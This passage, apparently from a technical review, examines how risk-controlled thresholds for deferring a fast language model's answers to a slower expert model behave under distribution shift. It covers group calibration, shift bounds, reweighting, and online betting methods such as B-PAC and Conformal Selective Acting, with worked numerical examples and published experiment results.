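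Groups may also overlap, since a question can be both difficult and about geometry. Ten yes-or-no labels would create up to 1,024 combinations, most with too few questions to calibrate. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate each overlapping group as a whole and combine the results. A system that defers to an expert can do the equivalent by keeping a fast answer only if its score is below the threshold of every group the question belongs to. This preserves each group's limit because extra deferrals can only lower the loss, but it adds expert calls.

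### When the mix of groups changes

Group guarantees also protect the average against one kind of distribution shift. If group j makes up a share p_j of the questions, the average loss is

$$R=\sum_j p_jR_j\le\varepsilon\sum_jp_j=\varepsilon.$$

The shares add up to one, so the limit holds for any mix. In the tutoring example, if geometry grows from 20 to 50 percent of the questions, the average loss under the single threshold rises from 2.8 to 5.5 percent. With separate thresholds that keep both subjects at or below 3 percent, the average loss can't exceed 3 percent. For this to hold with probability 1−α for every mix, all groups must meet the limit at once, so the developer has to divide α among the groups. The questions within each group must also keep the same distribution. Harder geometry questions, or a new subject, could still push the average loss above the limit.

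Salem and colleagues tested such a change on ARC-Challenge. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. With Qwen3-4B, the single threshold exceeded the 10 percent error limit in 47 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent when the mix stayed the same. Separate thresholds never exceeded it. This test exaggerated the effect because it defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty score. When the researchers used another model's score instead, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 31 percent of trials and separate thresholds did so in 2 percent. Some of the protection came not from grouping but from the separate thresholds being more conservative. In the first test, their mean error was 3.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for the single threshold.

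## When the questions change after calibration: from MATH-500 to AIME and code

Separate limits for known groups protect the average loss when the mix of groups changes, but not when the questions within a group get harder or a new kind of question arrives. *PAC Reasoning* tests its single threshold under such changes. It calibrates the threshold on 300 MATH-500 problems, then applies it to problems from AIME, a harder American competition for school students, and to programming tasks. Theorem 3.2 doesn't apply to these tests, because the calibration and test questions come from different distributions.

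### AIME problems mixed with MATH-500

In the first experiment, each test set has 200 problems, of which 20, 40 or 60 come from AIME and the rest from MATH-500. The experiment uses the binary loss, a tolerance of 3 percent and 100 repetitions. The last column of the table gives the token savings that the earlier identity implies.

| Score | AIME problems | Mean loss | Expert calls | Tokens saved, reported | Tokens saved, by the identity |
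|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 20 | 1.9% | 26.9% | 19.0% | 33% |
| Token probabilities | 40 | 2.2% | 32.6% | 6.6% | 28% |
| Token probabilities | 60 | 2.1% | 37.0% | 0.5% | 24% |
| Stated confidence | 20 | 2.1% | 30.2% | 19.8% | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 40 | 2.8% | 35.5% | 7.3% | 25% |
| Stated confidence | 60 | 2.9% | 39.6% | 1.2% | 22% |

The mean loss stayed below the tolerance in all six cases. Expert calls rose almost linearly with the number of AIME problems, which makes it possible to estimate the expert-call rate for each kind of problem. With token probabilities, the system sent about 22 percent of the MATH-500 problems to the expert, much as in the main experiment, and about 72 percent of the AIME problems.

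These extra calls held the loss down. The system kept about 78 percent of the fast answers on MATH-500 but only 28 percent on AIME, so the loss rate among kept answers could have been nearly three times as high on AIME without raising the average loss.

The results with stated confidence are less reassuring. The mean loss rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent, just under the tolerance of 3 percent, but individual runs may have exceeded it. On MATH-500 alone, the loss had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. If the loss varied as much on the mixtures, perhaps four in ten runs with 60 AIME problems went over 3 percent.

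The binary loss is zero when both models fail, so the total error may have risen much more than the table suggests. However, the paper doesn't report accuracy on the mixed test sets.

The reported token savings don't fit the identity that expert calls, token savings and the overhead r of trying the fast model first add up to 100 percent. The figures for each benchmark alone give an r of about 40 percent for MATH-500 and 35 percent for AIME, so r should be 39 or 40 percent in every mixture. The mixture figures imply values from 50 to 63 percent, which differ between the two scores even though the models and problems are the same. The mixture savings may be based on total tokens rather than an average of the savings on each question. Long AIME answers would then count for more, and most AIME problems go to the expert.

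### AIME alone, and code

For AIME alone, the researchers used a tolerance of 2 percent. With token probabilities, the system sent 98.3 percent of the problems to the expert, and its token savings fell to −33.2 percent. With stated confidence, it sent 78.3 percent to the expert, and its savings were −14.3 percent. These savings fit the identity. Part of the rise in expert calls comes from the stricter tolerance, since at 2 percent the system using token probabilities already sends 38.5 percent of MATH-500 problems to the expert.

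The mean loss was zero with token probabilities and 1.0 percent with stated confidence. The zero is weak evidence that calibration transfers, because the loss can't exceed the share of fast answers kept. That share was 1.7 percent, so the system would have met the tolerance even if every kept answer had been a loss. The system also used a third more tokens than the reasoning model would have used alone.

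The programming test used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, with a tolerance of 10 percent.

| Score | Mean loss | Expert calls | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 3.1% | 14.6% | 23.3% |
| Stated confidence | 7.3% | 0.6% | 45.8% |

This test could hardly have failed. With stated confidence, the system kept all but about one of the fast model's 164 answers, and its loss was only 7.3 percent. Using the fast model for everything would therefore have lost at most 7.9 percent, so any threshold would have met the tolerance. A tolerance of 5 percent would have been a better test. The fast model's loss on MATH-500 is 4.35 percent, so a lax threshold can easily pass calibration there, and it could then exceed 5 percent on the programs because stated confidence flagged almost none of them.

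The expert-call rate of 14.6 percent is also puzzling. At a tolerance of 10 percent, nearly every calibration on MATH-500 should accept the highest candidate threshold. If the grid of candidates ran up to 1, the system would then keep every answer without calling the expert. These runs probably took their candidates from the calibration scores, as the earlier versions of the method did, so programs that scored higher than every calibration problem went to the expert.

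### Errors that the score doesn't reveal

In the AIME tests, the uncertainty score rose on the harder questions, and the extra expert calls protected the user. But a shift can also make the fast model less accurate without changing its uncertainty score. For example, if a software company moves the menus in its product, the fast model keeps giving customers the old instructions, with the same high token probabilities as before.

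| | Fast answers kept | Loss among kept answers | Risk | Expert-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 2.5% | 2% | 20% |
| After the change | 80% | 10% | 8% | 20% |

The risk is four times as high, but the developer can't tell this from the expert-call rate and can discover it only by checking some of the kept answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues listed distribution shift among the conditions under which deferral by confidence can fail in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023).

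Experiments that move from easy to hard questions often show such failures. Gu and colleagues calibrated on one mathematics benchmark and tested on another. When the test set was harder, two of their models had error several times the target, while Qwen3-1.7B stayed close to it. When the test set was easier, those two models answered fewer questions than the target allowed. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for a method that certifies the opening steps of a chain of reasoning. With a limit of 5 percent, the risk was 14.8 percent when moving from arithmetic to GSM8K and 5.1 percent when moving from GSM8K to arithmetic.

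A threshold transferred to a new dataset can also be safe but useless. When Salem and colleagues calibrated on MMLU-Pro and tested on the easier ARC-Challenge, their Qwen and Gemma models answered no questions.

#### SHIFT-JEV

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story, and abstain when they are unsure. A first-failure search with the exact binomial bound sets the certified thresholds, which limit the error among accepted answers to 10 percent at 90 percent confidence. Some rules used calibration questions from only four familiar tasks, and others added two more tasks as stand-ins for unknown shifts.

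The tests covered nine changed conditions, including bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, MMLU's general-knowledge questions, altered frequencies of news topics, and reworded options. With three training runs per condition, each model had 27 tests. The table shows the average share of questions answered and the number of tests in which more than 10 percent of the answers were wrong.

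| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Tests over 10% | Qwen3-4B: answered | Tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold | 33% | 3 | 53% | 2 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |

The learned score combines the probability of the best option with other signals, such as its lead over the runner-up and the number of options. This helps because a top probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with 77. The full method also measures how unfamiliar each question looks and can apply a stricter threshold to unfamiliar ones, but this made little difference. The rule in the fourth row certifies one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the stand-ins, then applies the stricter one to every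 question. It had the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after looking at the results, so it needs a fresh test.

Conformal prediction sets did badly because they guarantee only how often the set of options contains the right one. A method can easily improve its counts in the table by abstaining. With a limit of 5 percent, for example, full SHIFT-JEV had no failures on either model, but it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4 percent of them with the larger.

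On MMLU, confident errors got past the certified threshold. In one training run, Qwen3-4B with the learned score answered 66.5 percent of the questions and got 16 percent of those wrong. The error exceeded the 10 percent limit in all 50 simulated streams of questions. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm lowered the error to 12.5 percent, but 84 percent of the streams still exceeded the limit. On the bank requests, the system deferred every request to the expert, which avoided errors but saved the expert no work.

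The researchers also removed the correct option from some questions, so every remaining option was wrong. Qwen3-4B with the learned score still answered about 83 percent of these questions.

Some shifts don't show up in the model's confidence. When the frequencies of the news topics changed, alarms based on confidence or on the text of the questions went off in at most 1 percent of streams. A test that counts how often the model chooses each topic detected the change in 95 percent of streams for the smaller model and 99 percent for the larger, after about 36 questions. It also raised false alarms in 6 and 10 percent of unchanged streams, respectively. The test needs a short list of possible answers, so it can't be used for mathematics or free text.

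### How much the risk can grow

Without the i.i.d. assumption, a weaker promise remains if the developer can limit the size of the shift. Let P be the distribution of the calibration questions and Q that of the questions in use, each including the models' answers and the correct ones. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event A:

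$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

With a binary loss, the risk at a fixed threshold is the probability of a single event, namely that the system keeps a fast answer and this answer is a loss. The shift can change this probability by at most the distance, so with probability at least 1−α over calibration,

$$R_Q(\hat u)\le R_P(\hat u)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\varepsilon+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proves the inequality for any bounded loss, with the distance multiplied by the range of the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a bound for the more general case where each calibration question may have its own distribution. That bound adds one distance per calibration question, so 300 questions with a distance of 0.01 each add 3 to the bound, making it uninformative for a loss that is at most 1. A single distance is enough when all the calibration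 questions come from one distribution.

Even the simple bound is loose. If a tenth of the questions are of a new kind, the distance can be as large as 0.10, which raises a tolerance of 3 percent to a limit of 13 percent. For the three AIME mixtures, the limits are 13, 23 and 33 percent, while the measured mean losses were between 2 and 3 percent. The limits are this high because the bound covers the case where the system keeps every AIME answer and all of them are losses.

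The expert-call rate can tighten the limit without any new labels. If the system keeps only 28 percent of the AIME answers, its loss on AIME is at most 28 percent. With 20 AIME problems in 200, and a risk on MATH-500 within the tolerance, the total risk is at most

$$0.9\times3\%+0.1\times28\%=5.5\%.$$

With 60 AIME problems, the limit is 10.5 percent. These limits are still well above 3 percent, but they hold no matter how confidently wrong the kept answers are.

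The other useful measure is the *density ratio* w, which compares how common something is under Q and under P. If nothing is more than B times as common in use as in calibration, then

$$R_Q(\hat u)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w\,\ell\,\mathbf 1\{U<\hat u\}\big]\le B\,R_P(\hat u)\le B\varepsilon.$$

In the tutoring example, geometry grew from 20 to 50 percent of the questions, so B is 2.5. The risk before the change was 2.8 percent, so the new risk can't exceed 7 percent. It was 5.5 percent. Adding the distance of 0.30 to the original risk gives a limit of 32.8 percent. The ratio gives a tighter limit here because it multiplies a small risk.

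A developer who expects a ratio of up to 2.5 can keep the original guarantee by calibrating at ε/2.5. For a tolerance of 3 percent, this means calibrating at 1.2 percent. With 300 calibration questions, the exact binomial bound then allows no losses instead of three, so the system will defer to the expert much more often.

Both limits depend on numbers that are hard to obtain. A classifier trained to tell old questions from new ones gives only a lower bound on the distance, so it can't establish that the distance is small. The ratio is infinite for any kind of question that never occurs in calibration. MATH-500 has no programming tasks, so no finite B covers the move to HumanEval.

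### Reweighting the calibration questions

If the developer knows how the questions have changed, the calibration set can sometimes be corrected. Under *covariate shift*, some questions become more or less common, but each question x keeps the same probability of a loss. With w(x) as the density ratio for question x, the new risk is

$$R_Q(u)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell\,\mathbf 1\{U(x)<u\}\big].$$

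In the tutoring example, the weights are 50/80 = 0.625 for algebra and 50/20 = 2.5 for geometry. With losses of 1 percent for algebra and 10 percent for geometry, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 5.5%, which is the correct risk on the new questions.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses the weights to get a high-confidence guarantee through *rejection sampling*. The method keeps each calibration question with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as every weight. The remaining questions are independent draws from the new distribution, so the usual bounds apply to them. With b = 2.5, the tutoring service keeps every geometry question and a quarter of the algebra questions. This leaves about 120 of the 300 questions, 60 from each subject. With that many questions and a tolerance of 3 percent, the exact bound again permits no losses.

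Large weights make the loss of data worse. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that cutting off the largest weights reduces the noise but generally biases the estimated risk.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- The probability of a loss on a given question hasn't changed.
- Every kind of question in use had some chance of appearing in calibration, and the density ratio has a known upper limit.
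- The developer knows the weights, or can estimate them and allow for the error.

The first assumption holds for mathematics if the weights are based on the full text of each problem, because the models and the correct answer stay the same and the text therefore determines the chance of a loss. But almost no text appears twice, so nobody can estimate such weights without further assumptions. The developer has to replace the text with something simpler, such as the subject or the uncertainty score. This makes the assumption much stronger, since it now requires geometry questions in the new stream to be as hard as the old ones, or answers with a score of 0.03 to be wrong as often as before.

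*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) provides evidence against such stability. It compares token probabilities with how often a model's repeated answers agree, and its results suggest that the relation changes from one dataset to another. In the software example, weighting by the score would not correct the estimate, because the scores are distributed as before. Every weight is therefore 1, and the estimated risk stays at 2 percent while the true risk is 8 percent.

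### Certifying a minimum share of answers as well

A system can meet any error limit by sending every new question to the expert, but the operator may not have enough experts. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies operators who need the accepted-answer error on new questions to be at most ε and the system to answer at least a share β of those questions itself. The procedure either returns a threshold that meets both limits with high confidence or refuses to certify one.

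Some pairs of limits are impossible with any amount of data. Suppose the model is wrong on 5 percent of the easier questions, which make up 40 percent of the stream, and on 40 percent of the rest. With an error limit of 10 percent, it can answer all the easier questions and add about 6.7 points of harder ones, since

$$\frac{0.40\times5\%+0.067\times40\%}{0.467}\approx10\%.$$

The largest possible share is therefore about 47 percent. An operator who needs 60 percent has to find a better model or accept more errors.

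If β is below the largest possible share, the amount of data required depends on the gap s between them. Liu and colleagues show that the two promises draw on different data. Labelled calibration questions establish the error, and unlabelled new questions establish the share answered. When the weights are known, the required numbers are roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled questions}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\beta}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled questions},$$

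where κ is the amount by which the error rate of the borderline questions exceeds ε. In the example, κ is 0.30. Halving the gap s quadruples both requirements.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer doesn't know the weights and has only an upper bound on the density ratio, no valid procedure can certify every achievable pair of limits, even with unlimited data. Intuitively, if no question appears twice, the labelled old questions and the unlabelled new ones can look the same whether the shift favours questions the model gets right or ones it gets wrong.

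Their practical procedure avoids this by dividing the questions into groups beforehand and assuming the weight is constant within each. It estimates the group weights on separate data and adds a margin for estimation error. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the true weights issued certificates in 583, and the practical version did so in 8. Neither version certified a threshold that broke either limit. A simpler plug-in rule with no such guarantee issued certificates in all 1,024 settings and had a failure rate significantly above the permitted level in 662.

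This caution requires many more samples. In one setting, the practical version needed about a million samples to certify every time, while the version with known weights needed 16,384. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights accounts for only part of the gap.

Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real questions. They calibrated on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and tested on NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles. The operator wanted at most 10 percent errors and at least 60 percent of questions answered. The procedure refused in all 1,000 resamples for both Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

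The refusals were justified, because a later check against the test answers showed that the largest possible share was about 5 percent for Llama and 21 percent for DeepSeek. But a procedure that certifies so rarely would probably also have refused an achievable request, so the result is weak evidence that it can distinguish achievable requests from unachievable ones. The plug-in rule issued certificates for Llama in 99.9 percent of the resamples, and about 28 percent of the answers were wrong.

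The assumption that weights are constant within groups can also fail without visible signs. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues made the questions with more errors more common *within* each group, and the practical version then certified thresholds that broke the limits. A service that groups questions by subject would have this problem if its new geometry questions were harder than the old ones.

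### Labels from the new source

The direct remedy is to recalibrate on questions from the new distribution. In each of Gu and colleagues' transfers between mathematics benchmarks, recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the new benchmark restored control of the error, although the system answered fewer questions. So few labels are enough because conformal risk control limits only the error averaged over calibration sets. Limiting the error to 3 percent with high confidence would take at least 99 labels.

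In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. Without retraining it, they switched to a harder benchmark, Omni-MATH, and calibrated on it a threshold for withholding answers. The model answered 30.3 percent of the problems wrongly without a threshold, and 5.8 percent with one calibrated for a target of 6.5 percent.

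Recalibration can't make an unsuitable model useful. Salem and colleagues tried to transfer thresholds between two sets of open-ended factual questions, but the system answered nothing, however many labelled examples from the new set they added. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) reports that thresholds transferred without recalibration broke a 10 percent error limit in 14 of 16 runs. The average error on the new datasets was between 40 and 84 percent, so even with a well-chosen threshold, the system would have had to withhold a large share of the outputs.

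New labels also take time to collect, and the old threshold remains in use until the developer has them. If the questions keep changing, each new calibration set may be out of date by the time it is ready.

### Questions chosen on purpose

So far, the new questions have been drawn at random from a different source. The i.i.d. assumption fails more fundamentally when a person deliberately chooses the questions. Suppose a threshold has a risk of 2 percent, so that on 2 in 100 ordinary questions the system keeps a fast answer that is worse than the expert's. If someone finds such questions and asks only those, the system will do worse than the expert every time.

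Both of the earlier limits are exact in this case. The chosen questions are 50 times as common as before, so the first limit is 50 × 2 percent, or 100 percent. The total variation distance is 0.98, so the second limit is 2 + 98 percent, which is also 100 percent.

Even without bad intentions, people may choose questions based on how a system handled earlier ones. Benchmark designers often look for questions that current models get wrong. A user in a hurry may rephrase a question until it gets a quick answer, which favours wordings with a low uncertainty score. In both cases, the questions are no longer independent draws. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of risk on ordinary questions more precise.

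## Recalibrating while the system runs: B-PAC and Conformal Selective Acting

A threshold chosen once can't adapt when the questions change. The developer could instead keep recording losses while the system runs and adjust the threshold accordingly. But the developer can measure a loss only when a question goes to the expert, because only then are there two answers to compare. When the system keeps the fast answer, any mistake in it reaches the user and isn't recorded.

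### Auditing the kept answers

B-PAC, which Yu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, deals with this by random audits. Questions at or above the current threshold go to the expert. Questions below it also go to the expert with a small probability ρ, usually 5 percent. The user then gets the expert's answer, which the system also uses to check whether the fast answer would have incurred a loss.

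The method weights losses as PAC labels do, so each loss found at a 5 percent audit rate counts as 20 losses. In the earlier example of the software company that moved its menus, the risk rose to 8 percent. Audits would find a loss on about 0.4 percent of all questions, and multiplying by 20 recovers the 8 percent. A system that counted unseen losses as zero would record only 0.4 percent.

For each candidate threshold u, B-PAC records

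$$Z_t(u)=(1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{loss on question } t}{\pi_t}$$

if the expert answered question t and its score was below u, and zero otherwise. The probability π_t of calling the expert is 1 at or above the current threshold and ρ below it. The factor 1−ρ allows for the audited users, who receive the expert's answer and so suffer no loss. On average, Z_t(u) equals the risk of running the system with threshold u. The method can also judge thresholds higher than the current one without extra audits, because the expert already answers those questions.

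Audits are harder to arrange when the expert is a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a human expert with a queue of questions. Every question that reveals something about the model's accuracy takes up the expert's time and lengthens the queue, and the system learns the result only after a delay.

### Betting on a threshold

An ordinary upper confidence bound is valid for only one look at the data. If a developer recomputes it after every question and raises the threshold whenever it passes, each check adds another chance of a false pass. B-PAC therefore needs evidence that stays valid no matter when it is checked.

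It gets this from an imaginary gambler for each candidate threshold, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the threshold is safe. Before each question, the gambler chooses a wager λ_t(u) from the earlier records only. The wealth then becomes

$$K_t(u)=K_{t-1}(u)\,\big(1+\lambda_t(u)\,(\varepsilon-Z_t(u))\big).$$

The gambler's wealth grows a little when the record is zero and falls when there is a substantial loss. If the threshold is unsafe, the average record exceeds ε, so the gambler loses money on average. The wealth is then a *supermartingale*, which *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes as a process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) shows that every supermartingale used for such tests is the wealth of someone making bets with no expected profit.

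*Ville's inequality* limits how often such a gambler can get rich. For a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

$$\mathbb P\big(K_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{at any time } t\big)\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops once their wealth reaches 1/α. Their expected wealth can't exceed the initial 1, so the probability of reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.1, a gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 10 percent chance of reaching ten, however long the game lasts.

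B-PAC therefore allows a threshold once its wealth reaches 1/α. After every question, it repeats the first-failure search over all the candidates.

#### Five rounds by hand

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, the audit probability is 0.5 and the current threshold is 0.2. The table shows how the wealth of the candidate threshold 0.3 changes with a constant wager of 0.5. A loss above the current threshold is recorded as 0.5, and a loss that an audit finds is recorded as 1.

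| Round | Score | What happens | Record | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | An audit finds no loss | 0 | 1.05 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 0.55 | The expert answers, and the score is above the candidate | 0 | 1.05 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.25 | The expert answers, and the fast answer was a loss | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.05 | The system keeps the fast answer without an audit | 0 | 1.05 | 0.926 |
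| 5 | 0.15 | An audit finds a loss | 1 | 0.55 | 0.509 |

In round 4 the wealth rises even though the kept answer may be wrong. The larger penalty in round 5 compensates for losses that go unaudited. With α = 0.1 the candidate needs a wealth of 10, which would take 48 rounds from the start without a recorded loss.

#### How quickly the wealth grows

When audits are rare, the gambler's wealth grows more slowly, because each loss an audit finds has a large weight and the wager must be small enough for the gambler to survive it. Yu and colleagues therefore set the audit probability to 70 percent for the first 200 questions and 5 percent afterwards. They adapt the wager to past records and cap it so that one loss removes at most 90 percent of the wealth.

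Under these settings, with ε = 0.08 and α = 0.1, a threshold with no losses reaches a wealth of 10 after nearly 50 questions. With 5 percent audits from the start, it would take about 600 questions. A Hoeffding bound with the same 5 percent audits, corrected for checking after every question, would take about 850,000. Its margin is proportional to the largest possible record, which is 19.

Betting also gives tighter bounds on ordinary calibration sets. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* compares three bounds on 716 combinations of models, datasets, scores and error limits. At strict limits, a betting test approved a threshold in 80 of them, the empirical Bernstein bound in 72 and Hoeffding's bound in 51.

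### What the two theorems control

If the questions are i.i.d., B-PAC's theorem gives

$$\mathbb P\big(R(\hat u_t)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } t\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof is the usual first-failure argument, which uses Ville's inequality to bound the probability that the lowest unsafe threshold ever passes. The developer can therefore check the system at any time and choose whether to stop or continue. The developer doesn't need a separate calibration set, since the expert answers everything until the first threshold passes.

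On an arbitrary stream, a threshold can be safe today and unsafe next month, so this proof no longer works. Yu and colleagues prove a weaker result under a stricter rule that divides α among the candidates. With their 1,001 candidates, equal shares and α = 0.1, a threshold needs a wealth of 10,010 instead of 10. At a constant wager, reaching that wealth takes four times as many questions without a loss.

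The second theorem bounds a weighted average over past questions:

$$L_t(u)=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\lambda_j(u)\,r_j(u)}{\sum_{j\le t}\lambda_j(u)},$$

where r_j(u) is the risk that threshold u would have had on question j, given what happened before it. With probability at least 1−α, this average is at most ε at every moment for the threshold then in use. The theorem doesn't bound the risk on the next question, or the losses that the system actually incurred under its earlier thresholds.

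For example, suppose a threshold's risk is 2 percent for 5,000 questions and then jumps to 8 percent. With equal wagers and a tolerance of 3 percent, the average risk stays within the tolerance for another 1,000 questions, although the current risk is far above it.

In practice the wagers are unequal. At ε = 0.08, the cap on the wager is about 15 times higher in the first 200 questions than later, so together those questions can outweigh nearly 3,000 later ones. The wager also drops to zero whenever the average record so far exceeds ε. While the wager is zero, the wealth stops falling and the questions have no weight in the theorem.

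#### A bad threshold can stay in use

Because of this zero wager, the looser rule, which requires a wealth of only 1/α, can keep a threshold after it has become unsafe. With ε = 0.08 and α = 0.1 as before, a low threshold with no recorded loss in the first 200 questions has a wealth of about 44,000. If the fast model then starts to lose on a fifth of all questions, while its scores on them stay below the threshold, the 5 percent audits find a loss about once in 100 questions.

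If the losses occur at regular intervals, the first reduces the wealth by 90 percent and the second by about 70 percent. The average record is then above 0.08, and the wager falls to zero. The wager recovers only briefly, and the wealth settles near 2,400, far above the required 10. B-PAC would keep using this threshold indefinitely, with a risk of 19 percent. The stricter rule would withdraw it after the first recorded loss. If the change came after another 2,000 questions without a loss, the looser rule would also withdraw the threshold, but only after roughly 1,000 more questions.

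Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend the looser rule for changing streams, because it saves more expert calls and kept the loss within the tolerance in their experiments. They used it in all their reported tests of B-PAC, so the results don't show how many expert calls the stricter rule would need. Periodically restarting the bets from 1 would remove old wealth, but the expert would have to answer everything again after each restart.

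### Experiments with B-PAC

The experiments use the same Qwen3-4B models as *PAC Reasoning*, with α = 0.1. Yu and colleagues kept only questions that the thinking model answered correctly or, for open-ended prompts, at least as well as the fast model. A live service can't select its questions this way, so its expert-call rate could be quite different.

#### Streams that become easier or harder

One stream combined 4,379 open-ended prompts from Magpie with 100 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With a tolerance of 0.08, B-PAC sent 19.0 percent of the questions to the expert and saved 41.4 percent of the tokens, with the measured loss below the tolerance. The start-up period and the audits account for at least 8 of those 19 percentage points. The offline *PAC Reasoning* method saved almost no tokens because its threshold, calibrated on the harder BIG-Bench Hard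 questions, was too strict for the Magpie prompts.

A language model scored each Magpie answer from 1 to 10, and the loss is the square root of the score difference as a share of the scale. An answer one point worse than the expert's therefore has a loss of about one third, so a tolerance of 0.08 allows about a quarter of the answers to be one point worse, rather than 8% of them.

In another stream, 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions were followed by 3,000 harder ones from BIG-Bench Hard, and the tolerated loss was 5 percent. The offline threshold, calibrated on the earlier questions, let the loss exceed that limit. B-PAC lowered its threshold and kept the measured loss below 5 percent.

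That measure is a running average since the start of the stream. If a system had no losses on the first 1,500 questions, it could lose on 7.5 percent of the remaining 3,000 and still finish at 5 percent. The published curves also show the mean and standard deviation over 100 runs. To test a guarantee that holds at every moment, we would want to know how many runs ever used a threshold with a risk above ε.

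#### Comparisons on one benchmark

On MMLU-Pro alone, with a tolerance of 8 percent, B-PAC sent 47.0 percent of the questions to the expert and saved 21.9 percent of the tokens. Its mean loss was about 3 percent, so most of the tolerance was unused. With either of two other uncertainty scores, it sent about 43 percent of the questions to the expert.

The Hoeffding version sent nearly everything to the expert. With a 5 percent audit rate, its margin after all 3,738 questions would be 0.96, twelve times the tolerance, even before correcting for the number of thresholds. The version that counted unseen losses as zero exceeded the tolerance. The prompting methods Chain of Draft and NoThinking saved slightly more tokens than B-PAC but had losses of 10 and 12 percent.

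When the questions don't change, B-PAC has less of an advantage over a fixed threshold. On MATH, its threshold approached the one from offline calibration, but B-PAC made slightly more expert calls, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the continuing audits. On Magpie, its threshold eventually rose above the fixed one. B-PAC also defers more early on, when it has little evidence.

### Conformal Selective Acting

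*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses the same kind of betting to limit the accepted-answer error. Its example is a hospital that updates its own medical model every week. A contract requires that, at every moment, at most 5 percent of the released answers fail an automatic check. The system withholds an answer when its uncertainty score is too high.

The method tracks a separate wealth for each of 15 candidate thresholds. A threshold's wealth rises when an answer it would release passes the check, falls when such an answer fails, and otherwise stays the same. The system uses the highest approved threshold and, in the main version, never withdraws an approval.

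#### The guarantee and its slack

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1−2δ, that the error among released answers is at most the target plus a slack at every moment, and the slack shrinks as more answers are released. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but the slack can be calculated from the proof. With Khosravi and Huo's δ of 0.1, it is about 18 percentage points after 100 released answers, 6 after 1,000 and 2 after 10,000. For the hospital, this means limits of 23, 11 and 7 percent, with only 80 percent confidence. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the contract's limit of 5 percent at every moment.

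The proof also assumes that a threshold stays safe once it has become safe, apart from a drift that the operator declares in advance and adds to the limit. A sudden fall in the model's accuracy would break this assumption. A second version restarts all the bets at fixed times. After each restart, the system needs roughly 100 to 400 questions before it can approve a threshold again.

#### Feedback on every answer

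The main version checks every answer, including those it withholds, because it needs the results to approve higher thresholds. This is practical when a program can compare the answer with a known result, a check that took 59 microseconds in one test. If the check required a reasoning model or a person, the system would call the expert on every question, so it would not reduce expert use.

Khosravi and Huo also describe a version that checks a random share of the answers and reweights the results. They tested it on 200 mathematics problems with an error target of 40 percent. When the system checked every answer, the error exceeded the target at some point in 1 of 20 runs. When it checked 10 or 20 percent of the answers, the error did so in 6 of 20. With 10 percent checked, the first approval came after about 705 questions instead of 70.

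#### Sixteen shift tests

The shift tests reorder questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and from GSM8K. Twelve tests combine four orders of the MedQA questions with error targets of 5, 10 and 20 percent. Three of these use a random order, so they have no shift. Four more tests use GSM8K with a target of 5 percent. Each test has ten runs. A violation means the running error among released answers exceeded the target at some point after an initial period.

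| Method | Tests with a violation | Tests with no answers released | Tests with answers and no violation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 of 160 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 3 | 36 of 160 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 | 2 | 40 of 160 |
| Conformal factuality | 7 | 8 | 1 | 51 of 160 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 1 | 135 of 160 |
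| Release everything | 16 | 0 | 0 | 160 of 160 |

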